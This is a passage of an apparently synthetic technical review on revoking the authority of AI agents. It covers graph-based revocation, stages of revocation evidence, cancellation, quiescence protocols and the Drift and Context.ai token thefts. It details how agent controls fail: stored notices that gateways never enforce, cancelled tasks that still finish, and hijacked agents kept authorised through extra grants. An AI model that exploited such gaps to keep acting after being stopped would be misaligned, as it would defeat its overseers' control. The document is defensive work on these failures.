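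The caveats can also include a status check. Birgisson and colleagues suggest one that requires fresh proof from a revocation-checking service with each request. Storj considered this but preferred its list, because the proofs would add delay and complexity and could not be added to macaroons already in use.

Bucci and colleagues argue that forbidding agents to pass on authority backfires, because an agent that can't delegate can still share its secret or relay another agent's requests. If agent C did either for agent D, D's actions would look like C's, and the issuer could stop D only by stopping C.

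### Why revoking everything below can go wrong

If every agent had a single source of authority, the grants would form a tree, and withdrawing one would correctly end everything below it. Chen and Su's request to revoke an agent and all its descendants fits this picture, as do the heartbeats that a child receives from its parent. An agent does have only one creator, but it can have several sources of authority, and the grants then form a graph:

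company → A → C → D

company → B → C

When the company withdraws A's grant, a cascade that revokes C and everything below it stops both C and D. But B's grant to C is still in force, so both agents should have kept working, and stopping them is over-revocation.

Giving C a separate token for each source only partly solves the problem. If the token C got through A is revoked, C can still use its token from B. But under Yakung's scheme D's token has only one parent, so if C derived it from the revoked token, D can't continue until C issues it another one.

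Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for such graphs. Withdrawing a grant should end the authority of exactly those agents for which every path from the root (here, the company) went through that grant. If G is the graph of grants, e is the one withdrawn, and reach(G) is the set of agents that some path from a root reaches, the agents that lose authority are:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

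The backslash means "minus". With all the grants in place, the company reaches A, B, C and D. Without A's grant to C, it still reaches all four through B, so the difference is empty and nobody loses authority.

Software follows the grants from the root and marks every agent it reaches, then deletes e and repeats the process. The agents marked only the first time lose their authority. Each pass visits every agent and grant at most once, so the time grows in proportion to their combined number. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the typical time was 0.17 milliseconds for 200 agents and 2.15 milliseconds for 2,000.

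A cascade can also stop too few agents. Suppose B never authorised C, and D belongs to an outside payment firm. Withdrawing A's grant should then end the authority of both C and D. But the company's revocation system covers only the company's own agents, so it revokes C while D keeps paying invoices. Liu and colleagues call this under-revocation and treat it as a security failure, whereas over-revocation is a failure of availability.

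Withdrawing several grants at once needs extra care. If A and B both withdraw from C, nothing authorises C any more. But a system that asks about each grant separately gets the answer "nobody" twice, because each time the other grant is still in the graph. For a set R of withdrawn grants, the correct calculation removes them all first:

T(R, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without R)

The table shows what each method would do if D belonged to the payment firm throughout.

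| Grants withdrawn | Who should lose authority | Full cascade from C | Cascade within the company | Each grant considered separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's, while B's is in force | Nobody | C and D | C | Nobody |
| A's, and B never gave one | C and D | C and D | C | C and D |
| A's and B's together | C and D | C and D | C | Nobody |

The error in the last cell occurs when both calculations start from the original graph, which can happen if two servers handle the withdrawals at the same time. A system avoids this error if it updates the graph after the first withdrawal and before calculating the second.

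### Why current permissions are not enough

Applying the rule requires a record of who granted what to whom. A list of current permissions is not enough, because C has the same permissions whether it got them from A alone or from both A and B. If A withdraws its grant, C should lose the permissions in the first case and keep them in the second.

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, calculate how much information a list of current permissions leaves out. Suppose a root authorises the first of N agents, and each agent authorises the next. The root or any agent may also have granted authority directly to an agent beyond the next one in the chain. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible grants of this kind, and none of them changes who can reach whom. With 10 agents there are 45, so about 35 trillion (2⁴⁵) different sets of grants produce the same current permissions. For each of the 45,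 there is some series of revocations after which the remaining permissions depend on whether that grant was made.

Recording the difference takes only 45 bits, so storage is not an obstacle as long as the system keeps the right information. Limiting each agent to one source would take less storage, but C would lose the alternative sources that keep it working when A withdraws.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models could make these decisions. The test used pairs of cases with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers. Four open-weight models that saw only a short extract of the history got both answers right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When the prompt also contained a trusted decision for the current request, they got both right in 15 or 16 pairs. The extracts may have left out the relevant grant, so the low scores don't necessarily reflect poor reasoning.

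### Proving the result to another organisation

The payment firm needs to know that D has lost its authority, but it may not have the company's full graph. In Liu and colleagues' design, it receives a signed proof with one list of agents that lose authority and another of agents that keep it. It checks three things:

1. Every agent that keeps its authority has a chain of signed, unrevoked grants from a root.
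2. For every agent that loses authority, that agent's own organisation has signed a complete list of the grants it accepted. Any unrevoked grant on this list comes from another agent that also loses authority.
3. The two lists do not overlap, and together they match a roster of agents signed by the group of organisations.

The second check prevents a dishonest sender from hiding B's grant to make C look cut off. For a graph of 2,000 agents, verifying the proof took 464 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent on signatures. A service does this when a revocation arrives, not at every call. The proof is about two-thirds the size of the full graph, so it reveals a lot about who works with whom.

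The roster may be the hardest part to arrange. Bucci and colleagues point out that companies linked through subcontractors often have no direct relationship. These companies would have to agree on who signs the roster. Liu and colleagues also leave it to other systems to deliver the proof.

### What the LangGraph tests measured

Liu and colleagues tried the rule on LangGraph, a toolkit for building workflows of agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. The 500 runs produced 2,000 signed grants among agents with labels for 20 organisations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one source of authority, and in 8, organisations shared an agent.

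They then replayed the runs and withdrew grants one at a time. In 320 cases, the agent that lost a grant still had another. VERA's rule let the agent keep its authority in all of these cases, while a tree cascade revoked it every time. Over a larger set of 1,960 withdrawals, the tree cascade stopped exactly the right agents 35.7% of the time. A cascade confined to one organisation did so 49.0% of the time, but missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the correct result crossed an organisational boundary. The software also rejected 500 revocations from signers who had no right to make them, and 260 proofs that left out a grant.

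VERA scored perfectly, but its own rule defined the correct answers, so the score shows that the software implements the rule. The cascades' scores measure how far they depart from that rule. Rechecking every agent against the complete graph also scored perfectly. VERA's practical advantage is that the service doesn't need to hold the whole graph.

The results are weak evidence of how often these errors happen in practice. Liu and colleagues designed the workflows, and the 20 repeats of each were deterministic, so probably only 16 of the 320 cases are distinct.

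Liu and colleagues' stress tests on randomly generated graphs have the same limitation. The results depend on how many shared agents the generator creates, and Liu and colleagues describe the graphs as stress tests, not as estimates of prevalence. In one family of graphs, the tree cascade stopped too many agents at every withdrawal tested. The average number stopped unnecessarily ranged from 5.9 in the mildest setting (100 agents) to 79.7 in the worst (2,000 agents). Another test withdrew two to four grants at once, 39,991 times. In about 21% of these cases, considering each grant separately missed at least one agent that should have been stopped, but it never missed more than five.

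Liu and colleagues extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 LangGraph applications by other developers. In 31 of the graphs, at least two steps led to the same step, so shared agents don't seem to be rare. This is limited evidence, though, because an arrow in these graphs shows that one step can follow another, which doesn't always mean that the first grants authority to the second. The code also contains no record of authority being revoked.

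### When one surviving source is not enough

Under VERA's rule, any one source is sufficient. Liu and colleagues note that the rule doesn't cover policies that require all of an agent's sources, or some minimum number of them. Suppose the company lets C place orders above $10,000 only with grants from both the finance department and the head of the department that wants the goods. If finance withdraws its grant, a path from the department head remains, so VERA's rule would wrongly leave C authorised.

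Zhu and Wang, in their work on long-running agents, handle such policies by listing the smallest sets of sources that would be enough. If the company's director can also approve large orders alone, C's list has two entries:

{finance, department head}, {director}

C has authority as long as every source in at least one set is still in force. A policy that requires any two of three managers has three sets:

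{1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}

If manager 1 withdraws approval, the set {2, 3} is still complete. If manager 2 then withdraws too, no complete set remains and C has to stop, even though manager 3 still approves.

Each piece of work also records which set it currently relies on. Otherwise C could finish a job that A had ordered by pointing to B's unrelated grant, and A's withdrawn authority would survive under another name. Zhu and Wang call this laundering. To continue the job, C needs a new authorisation decision based on a set that is still in force and doesn't include the withdrawn grant. The system switches the job to that set in a single step, without changing what the job does, and issues a receipt that works only once. D doesn't inherit the switch automatically. It needs its own receipt unless the same step covers it. (What happens to work already in progress under the withdrawn grant is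 a separate matter.)

The surviving grant may also be narrower than the revoked one. If A allowed C to spend $10,000 and B allows only $500, C should still be able to spend after A's grant is revoked, but only up to $500. The issuer therefore has to apply the rule to each permission separately.

### Sparing legitimate work or cutting off an attacker

A rule that preserves every agent with another source of authority works well when a project ends or a department no longer needs a helper, but badly when somebody has hijacked the agent. If A discovers that an attacker controls C and withdraws its grant, the attacker can still act through C under B's grant. The attacker can prepare for this by having C collect grants from as many other agents as possible, since each adds another path that can keep C authorised. Circular grants would not help, because C and D cannot keep each other authorised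 without some path from a root.

Liu and colleagues accept that revoking an agent as a whole suits a stolen key better than withdrawing one grant. A revocation request should therefore state whether it concerns a grant or an agent:

| Reason | What to withdraw | Effect on C | Effect on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities no longer needs C | A's grant to C | Works for B only | Keeps working |
| Both departments stop using C | Both grants, in one request | Stops | Stops, unless it has another source |
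| An attacker controls C | All of C's grants and tokens | Stops | Loses C's grant; suspend it if it has others |
| An attacker controls A | All of A's grants and tokens | Keeps B's grant; suspend it during an investigation | Suspend it too if C passed on work from A |

The suspensions in the last two rows go further than VERA's rule. Even if D has an independent grant from the payment firm, it may still hold false invoices or instructions from C. The graph shows who authorised D but not who influenced it, so a suspension gives the company time to find out.

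If the company stops A and later restores it, it has to decide what happens to the grants A had made. Choi and colleagues distinguish systems that delete grants made by agents without authority from systems that keep them on file. If the grants are kept, restoring A would bring them all back at once, including any that the attacker had made, which is convenient after a false alarm but dangerous after a real attack. UCAN, a format for chains of signed delegations, makes revocations permanent, so correcting a mistaken revocation requires a new delegation. After an attack, this gives the company a chance to review each grant before A makes it again.

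## How to tell whether a revocation has taken effect

A company that withdraws an agent's grants after an attack needs to know when the agent can do no more harm. The first confirmation it receives usually arrives before then. Even the optional completion notice in Parecki's draft shows only that the issuer has revoked the user's tokens and required a new sign-in. It does not show whether the sellers' gateways now refuse the agent, or whether its orders have stopped.

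*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) separates six events that someone might report as "revoked". In its design, the issuer sends notices to programs called receivers, and each receiver passes them on to a group of gateways.

| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | No gateway knows about it |
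| C1 | The issuer's system has queued a signed notice | The notice may not arrive |
| C2 | A receiver has acknowledged the notice | The receiver may lose it |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the notice | The notice may not reach the gateways |
| C4 | Every gateway has stored a rule to refuse the agent and returned a receipt | Work accepted earlier may still take effect |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has followed during a set period | An effect may come later, or through a gateway that nobody listed |

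Let e be the permission withdrawn, G(e) the gateways that might accept it, and W the period of observation. The revocation is complete if:

Complete(e, W) = C0(e) ∧ [C4(g, e) ∧ C5(g, e, W) for every g in G(e)]

The formula leaves out C1 to C3. They help an engineer find where a notice got stuck, but they are not evidence that anything has stopped.

### Why delivery cannot settle the question

A monitor that receives evidence only up to C3 can't tell whether a revocation has taken effect, because the same evidence is consistent with two outcomes. In one, every gateway installs the refusal and all the agent's calls fail. In the other, the link between a receiver and one of its gateways is down, so that gateway keeps its saved permission and lets an order through. The monitor has to give the same answer in both cases, so either it wrongly reports completion in the second or it can never confirm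 completion in the first.

The difference arises after delivery, so better delivery records would not help. The monitor needs either evidence from the gateways and the systems they protect or a stronger assumption about how gateways behave when they receive no messages. Deochake's heartbeats provide such an assumption. Once the company has stopped the parent agent, it can wait 40 seconds and know, without any receipts, that sellers with accurate clocks will refuse the child's new calls.

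### A stored notice and 112 effects

Liu and colleagues reproduced the second case on 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent revocation notices to two receivers, each responsible for four of eight gateways. The gateways sat in front of a file service and a database. A firewall rule on the second receiver blocked only its messages to its four gateways, so the receiver still got notices and calls still reached every gateway.

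Each condition had 30 rounds of 225 calls. Each call would create one file or one database row if a gateway allowed it.

| Condition | Evidence from the second receiver | Calls that took effect, of 6,750 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Acknowledged, stored, four gateway receipts | 0 |
| Fault | Acknowledged, stored, no gateway receipts | 3,360 |
| Fault removed | Acknowledged, stored, four gateway receipts | 0 |

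With the fault in place, 112 of the 225 calls took effect in every round. The counts came from the file service and the database, so they don't depend on what the gateways reported. A second set of 16 machines produced the same totals.

The fraction, 49.78%, was known in advance because the test assigned calls to gateways in rotation, which gave the second receiver's four gateways 112 of the 225 calls. If the fault had cut off only one of those gateways, 28 calls would have taken effect. The experiment therefore measures what such a fault does once it occurs, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading the figure as an incident rate. The 60 identical rounds show that the result is repeatable, but they aren't 60 independent samples.

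The fault is also hard to repair. Keycloak correctly recorded the notice as delivered because it had received an acknowledgement. A receiver can also poll Keycloak for notices, which worked in a separate test, but polling returns only pending notices, so it would not return this one. A retry has to be triggered by missing gateway receipts, because the earlier steps show no error.

### The same fault with a live agent

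The calls in that experiment followed a fixed list. Liu and colleagues also ran an agent that could react to what happened. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, on ten tasks from MCPMark, a benchmark for tool-using agents. They revoked the agent's session after its first tool call finished but before the agent saw the result.

| | All gateways enforced the revocation | Notice stored but not enforced |
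|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31, all refused | 344, all allowed |
| Later effects | 0 | 145 |

The difference between 31 and 344 calls is partly due to how agents respond to refusal. Agents that were refused made about two more calls each and gave up, while agents that weren't refused made about 19. The number of effects matters more, and it was 0 for the agents that were refused and 145 for the others. Two of the 18 agents with working access changed nothing, so a missed revocation makes harm possible but not certain. The agents also did their work poorly, since only 4 of 60 runs passed the benchmark's own check, even though 20 of the 60 had no revocation.

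### A monitor, and two hypotheses that failed

Liu and colleagues turned the six stages into a monitor. The operator sets the list of gateways, the expected calls and the observation period. The monitor then collects receipts and effects and returns one of four verdicts: complete within those bounds, partially enforced, indeterminate or violated. A late receipt doesn't erase a violation, so the verdict is still "violated" if a gateway lets an order through and then catches up.

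In an audit of eight constructed cases, only one revocation was complete. A rule that accepted C3 as proof of completion passed all eight. A rule that waited for every gateway receipt (C4) wrongly passed five, three of them with forbidden effects. The monitor made no errors, but it was judged against its own definition.

One of the failed hypotheses concerned the number of messages. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways, Liu and colleagues compared regular polling of a log with a combination of direct notices and independent repair. Independent repair lets gateways also get missing revocations from one another or from a public log. They set a limit of 8.1 messages per gateway in advance.

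| Direct notices suppressed | Method | Calls accepted after revocation, per gateway | Messages per gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Notices with repair | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| 20% | Polling | 50.5 | 6.0 |
| 50% | Notices with repair | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| 50% | Polling | 50.5 | 6.0 |

At 50%, repair exceeded the limit and failed the test. It still let through about a thirtieth as many calls as polling, using 3.5 extra messages. A company whose agents place $20,000 orders would probably accept the extra messages, so the failure reflects the chosen limit more than the value of repair.

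The other hypothesis was that risk-aware scheduling would improve two measures of harm by at least 30% over a uniform schedule. On 204 recorded benchmark runs, risk-aware scheduling did slightly worse on both.

### Work that outlives its credential

C5 covers a fixed period, and some work waits longer than anybody would watch. If the purchasing agent has scheduled an order for the first of next month, an hour without new orders is no evidence about that one. Zhu and Wang list the forms in which authority can survive the agent that used it:

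| What remains | Why revoking the agent's token may not stop it | What would |
|---|---|---|
| A queued job | The queue accepted it earlier and may not check the token again | A check when a worker picks the job up, and a final receipt for each job already accepted |
| A scheduled task | It starts by itself | Disabling the schedule and checking anything it has already started |
| A reservation | The service may complete it without consulting the token | A check at the moment of completion |
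| A derived token | It has its own identifier and expiry date | Revoking it too, which requires a record of where it came from |

### Cancelling a task

Such work can be cancelled, but cancellation often only asks whoever is running a task to stop it. Revocation instead tells services to refuse requests that rely on a credential.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a specification for long-running tool calls, a server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task but doesn't have to stop the work. The task may keep running after the acknowledgement and even finish normally. The client may delete its own record of the task as soon as it has requested cancellation, and it would then never find out whether the work stopped. According to Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, the documentation for an agent toolkit, the status "canceled" likewise acknowledges the intention to cancel but doesn't prove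 that a running worker has stopped.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested cancellation in six agent toolkits. In each of the five written in Python, a tool running on a separate thread completed its action after the caller had seen the cancellation. Three of these stopped the same tool cleanly when it was written so that Python could interrupt it. In the sixth toolkit, which runs on JavaScript, even a tool written in the equivalent way finished its action. Users would find it hard to predict whether a cancellation will stop a tool, since that depends on how its developer wrote it.

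Timeouts had similar problems, although one toolkit didn't allow timeouts on a tool it couldn't interrupt. Khan proposes a gate outside the toolkit that refuses actions from a cancelled run. The gate blocked all the violations in the tests, but it is reliable only if no action can bypass it.

### Signs of completion in ordinary software

A service can appear to have finished a revocation before it has. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested three widely used systems: Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, and NATS and Kafka, which carry messages between programs. The tests paused work after it had passed its permission check, withdrew the permission or cleared the queue, waited for a sign that this was complete, and then let the work continue.

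| System | Sign of completion | What happened next | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | New requests were refused | The paused request saved its object, in 30 of 30 trials | Check the permission again just before saving |
| NATS | The queue showed no stored or pending messages | A job already handed to an application published its result, in 30 of 30 | Wait for such jobs to finish before reporting completion |
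| Kafka | Kafka reported the permission deleted | A server that hadn't caught up let a request write its data, in 10 of 10 | Refuse new use, and wait for earlier requests to finish |

In the tests, every repair reduced the unwanted effects to zero and let legitimate work finish. The Kubernetes repair still leaves a small gap between the second check and the save, because they are separate steps. Santos-Grueiro paused the work at the worst possible moment, so the counts show that the unwanted effects are possible but don't measure how often they happen.

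Kafka is the most instructive of the three because Santos-Grueiro's first repair was wrong. The repair waited until every server in the test had applied the deletion, which is C4 in Liu and colleagues' terms. New requests then failed on every server, but a paused request that had already passed the check could still write its data.

The repair that worked tags each request with the version of the permission that admitted it. A revocation closes that version, then waits for the last request carrying it to finish. Other users' requests continue in the meantime. In tests under load, the full repair reduced throughput by 15 to 19%. Once the servers had current information, it typically added 19 milliseconds between the deletion and the report of success.

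### Retiring one source of authority everywhere

Each of Santos-Grueiro's repairs concerns one system, but an agent's work can spread over several. Zhu and Wang give an example in which a queued message survives the controller's shutdown. Two sources, A and B, have authorised the remote worker. Work under A has also made a reservation with another service, and the worker can still turn that reservation into a purchase. Shutting down the worker would prevent the purchase, but it would be over-revocation because B's grant is still in force.

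Zhu and Wang call the goal "root-scoped quiescence". A root is an original source of authority, such as A. Quiescence here means that nothing further can take effect on A's authority at any of the listed services, and that somebody has accounted for everything that did take effect while the shutdown spread. Work under B may continue. The protocol runs as follows:

1. The cut. A ledger retires A's current authority in one permanent step. The same step freezes the list of services involved and the list of messages in transit under A. From this point nobody can issue or pass on authority from A, but work that already has it may continue.
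2. The fences. Each service learns of the cut and installs a fence, a rule that refuses any later action relying on the retired authority.
3. The accounting. Each service reports what became of every piece of A's work: it ended, the fence stopped it, it took effect before the fence, or it moved to B's authority through a separate decision. Anything that took effect before the fence needs a signed receipt.
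4. The messages. The services match every message in transit against a final answer.
5. The verdict. A separate verifier combines the reports.

Suppose a credential is revoked at 9:00:00. The queue installs its fence, the point after which it refuses the credential, at 9:00:02, and a payment service installs its own at 9:00:05. A payment that the service accepts at 9:00:03 goes through, and the service must produce a receipt for it. The service refuses a payment that arrives at 9:00:06. The exposure window therefore lasts five seconds, from the revocation to the last fence. Companies don't have to compare clocks, because each service only has to record whether it accepted an action before or after its own fence.

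Messages need separate treatment because every service can be idle while work is still on its way. One service might report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and another an empty inbox just before it accepts that message. Both reports are true, and together they are misleading. Zhu and Wang therefore give each message a unique identifier. Let T be the messages on the frozen list, S those that the services report having sent, and R those with a final answer, meaning that a listed job accepted the message, a fence refused it or it expired. The accounts balance only if:

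S = T = R

These are sets of identifiers. Comparing totals would be weaker, since one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

| Verdict | Grounds | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every service has a fence, and all of A's work and messages have an accepted outcome | Rely on A's authority having no further effect at the listed services |
| Not quiescent | Some of A's work is known to be live, a message has no answer, or a service accepted an action after its fence | Stop that work, or move it to another source |
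| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory | Obtain the evidence, or isolate the service |

If a job is known to be live and evidence is also missing, the verdict is "not quiescent", because one live job is enough to rule out quiescence. Waiting longer never changes either of the last two verdicts to the first.

### The 17 test cases

Zhu and Wang built a working version and ran 17 cases on it, seven of which tested whether a late action could still take effect. In the comparison of cancelling, cutting and fencing, a worker process scheduled the action before anyone intervened, so the test conditions differed only in the intervention.

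| Intervention | Late actions that took effect |
|---|---|
| Cancellation, acknowledged | 2 of 2 |
| Cut without a fence | 1 of 1 |
| Cut and fence | 0 of 2 |
| Cut and fence, then a restart or a process with outdated records | 0 of 2 |

The third row differs from the second only in the fence, so the fence stopped the action. Revoking A's authority in the ledger, which is roughly what an issuer does when it revokes a credential, did not stop the action.

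The other ten cases included unanswered messages, missing fences, moving work to B, and attempts to reuse or alter a certificate. All 17 cases came out as expected. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered so that the hashes still matched. The whole suite ran locally with dummy effects and no real service, so it is evidence that the logic works as designed. It doesn't show whether a commercial queue or payment company would install such fences and sign such reports, which the guarantee requires.

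### Services that reveal too little

Two of the 17 cases ended as indeterminate because a service was opaque or had no fence. A service is opaque if it offers no fence, enforced expiry, receipt or reliable way to look up a job's final state. A case with an opaque service must stay indeterminate for a reason similar to the one given for C3. A service that has dropped the job and one that will run it tonight could send the same acknowledgement, so no rule that uses only that evidence can be right about both.

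Opaque services may well be common. A server that meets only the Model Context Protocol's requirements would be opaque, because it can acknowledge a cancellation and continue the operation anyway. Santos-Grueiro checked eight operations for the evidence needed to reach a verdict, and seven lacked it. That audit was too small and selective to estimate how many services would fail.

If a service will never provide the evidence an operator needs, the operator can still limit what the unknown job could do, for instance by asking the bank to block payments to that supplier or by closing the network route the job would need. The job's status would still be unknown, but that would matter less. It would be better for a company to ask about fences and receipts before it lets an agent delegate work to a service, while it can still choose a different one.

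### Reversing what has already happened

A verdict of "quiescent" can be correct even if the agent has already bought 500 chairs. The payment accepted at 9:00:03 has a receipt, but the money is gone. Zhu and Wang treat recovering it as a separate task that needs its own authorisation.

The usual method comes from databases. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a "saga" splits a long transaction into small steps and pairs each with an operation that can undo its effects. For the chairs, the pairs might be:

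| Step | Compensating operation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the chairs | Release the reservation | Another customer may have gone elsewhere |
| Pay the seller | Request a refund | Fees, and a delay |
| Email the order to a warehouse | Send a correction | Somebody has read the first email |

The last row is the hard one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists as open problems effects that nobody can reverse, such as a sent email, and agents whose actions have become entangled. For example, if a second agent has already booked a van to collect the chairs, cancelling the chairs still leaves the van booked.

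*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensating operation can also fail or lack permission. An error message, like a timeout on an order, doesn't prove that nothing happened, so the company should find out whether the payment went through before asking for a refund.

Revocation makes the permission problem worse, because the credential that paid for the chairs may be the one needed to return them. Under the *Five-Plane* architecture, a policy that permits an action would also permit reversing it if the reasons for the action no longer hold. That seems reasonable when a project has ended but unwise when an attacker controls the agent, because the attacker could use refunds to move money. In that case, it would be safer for the operator to make the reversals itself, using a new credential that covers only the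 transactions on the receipts.

Little research addresses this question. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between tasks, examined 435 works and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back a change. None tested whether an agent's outside effects could be reversed after its authority had lapsed. The survey recommends linking every such effect to the records that justified it, so that an operator who later finds a bad record can list the effects to undo.

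## What revocation achieved in real incidents, and what it cannot reach

Fences, receipts and status checks take effect only after an issuer decides to revoke. In two incidents involving AI products, much of the harm came before that decision. Both began with stolen OAuth tokens. In August 2025 an attacker used tokens belonging to Drift, a chat agent for company websites, to copy customer records that companies stored in Salesforce. In April 2026 the hosting company Vercel disclosed that an attacker had got into its systems through Context.ai, a maker of AI office tools.

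### The Drift tokens

Drift held a token for each Salesforce account that customers had connected to it, so anyone who broke into Drift could reach many companies at once. The intrusion began on 22 March 2025, according to a security notice in the *Trust Center* of Salesloft, which owns Drift. The attacker used Salesloft's GitHub account until June, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Salesloft has not published the date of the theft, and CyberScoop pointed out that it also did not explain how the attacker got into its GitHub account.

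Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the misuse from 8 August to at least 18 August. They conclude that the attacker, who searched the copied records for passwords and cloud access keys, mainly wanted more credentials. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations.

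One of the victims, Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | The attacker logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen credential |
| 13–14 August | The attacker studies how the records are organised, counts them and looks up the limits on requests |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 | The attacker starts to export the text of customers' support cases |
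| 17 August, 11:15:18 | The export finishes |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce for all customers |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare disables the Drift account and revokes its secrets |

Salesloft announced that it had detected the problem and revoked the connections on the same day, two days after the last misuse that investigators reported. The revocation kept the attacker from using those tokens again, but there is no evidence that it interrupted a theft.

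The revocation was also too narrow. Salesloft at first believed the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, 19 days after the misuse. When an attacker has reached the place where an agent stores its tokens, revoking all of them is safer than revoking only those known to have been misused.

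Salesloft could not revoke the API keys that some customers had used to connect Drift to other software, so it asked those customers to revoke them. Workday, another affected company, learned of the problem on 23 August and invalidated Drift's tokens itself.

Cutting off access more broadly also causes more disruption. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September. Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main product too, although Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, found only limited reconnaissance there.

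The stolen records also contained credentials. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in the copied support cases, where customers had pasted them while asking for help. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. Revoking Drift's tokens on 20 August had no effect on these 104, because Cloudflare had issued them and did not yet know about the theft.

### The Context.ai token

Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) traces the second incident to password-stealing malware that infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026. The evidence is circumstantial. This was the only such infection at Context.ai in Hudson Rock's records, and it exposed credentials that could have let an intruder in.

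In March, an intruder broke into Context.ai's cloud environment. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the company stopped the intrusion, hired investigators, informed one customer, and shut down the environment and the consumer product that ran on it. The company did not learn until April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably copied some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown.

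One of those users was a Vercel employee who had signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, then their Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. The attacker could read customers' environment variables, the settings where developers often keep passwords and keys, unless customers had marked them as sensitive.

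Closing the cloud environment did not by itself revoke the tokens. Stopping an agent's process likewise leaves its credentials usable by anyone with a copy. Context.ai was abandoning the product, so revoking every token it held would have disrupted users very little. Whether that would have protected Vercel depends on when the attacker first used the stolen token. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) puts the first use in March, but neither Context.ai nor Vercel has given a date.

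Neither company has published a revocation date. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) quotes a security researcher who noticed that Context.ai's browser extension had disappeared from Chrome's store on 27 March and that Google had deleted the associated account. Removing an extension from a store does not necessarily revoke the tokens it obtained. Google had deleted the account by 20 April, but the exact date is unknown.

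| | Drift's Salesforce tokens | Drift Email tokens | Context.ai's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Not published | Not published | By March 2026, before the environment closed |
| First known misuse | 8 August 2025 | 9 August 2025 | March 2026, according to Trend Micro |
| Detection | 20 August | 28 August | Intrusion in March, token theft in April |
| Revocation | 20 August | 28 August | Not published |
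| From misuse to revocation | 12 days | 19 days | Unknown |

### The delay before the decision

The time during which an attacker can misuse a credential has two parts:

time of misuse = time until somebody decides to revoke + time until services enforce the decision

A status check at each use shortens only the second part, the delay between revocation and enforcement. For Drift's Salesforce tokens, the first part lasted about 12 days, or 288 hours, and the stolen tokens would have passed every check during that time. If Salesforce had accepted one-hour tokens without checking their status, they could have kept working for up to an hour after revocation. A live check would then have cut the total from at most 289 hours to 288, or about 0.3%.

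Earlier detection could have made much more difference. The attacker spent about four and a half days inside Cloudflare's Salesforce account before finishing the export, so an alert on any of the first four days would have left time to prevent it. The export took 202 seconds, so an alert when it began would have left a person almost no time to respond.

Fast detection loses much of its value if services keep accepting a token for an hour afterward. In that hour, an attacker could repeat an export of that size 17 times. Ghifiardi's decoy server, by contrast, led to a refusal within about a third of a second.

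A different check at the time of use might have refused Drift's stolen tokens from the start. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of network addresses, and it listed as malicious the addresses the attacker had used to log in to Cloudflare's account. If that account had accepted Drift's credential only from the known addresses, those logins would have failed even if no one had detected the theft. Requiring proof of a private key, as Singla does for sensitive actions, has a similar effect. Either check might still have failed here, because the attacker had also been inside Drift's own cloud environment.

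Cloudflare responded by replacing the secrets of its connected services every week. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen secret, but an attacker who needs four and a half days, as in the Cloudflare theft, can still finish between replacements. If that theft had started at a random point in the weekly cycle, a replacement would have interrupted it about 64% of the time (4.5 / 7).

In several cases, someone outside the affected company had a warning before the company did. Hudson Rock had the data from the infected Context.ai computer for more than a month before Vercel disclosed the breach. It argues that revoking the exposed credentials immediately would have prevented the whole attack. That is plausible if the attacker used those credentials, but Hudson Rock sells this kind of warning, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Trend Micro reports that on 10 April, nine days before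 Vercel's disclosure, OpenAI warned a Vercel customer about a leaked API key. The customer said the key had never existed outside Vercel. This is one person's account, and it does not prove that Vercel knew of the breach by then.

A leak also does not always lead to revocation. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes a leaked master key for LiteLLM, software that connects programs to language models. Nobody had revoked it, so better status checks would not have stopped the attackers, who used the key to steal GitHub tokens and publish a malicious software package that stole more credentials.

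### What the rules require

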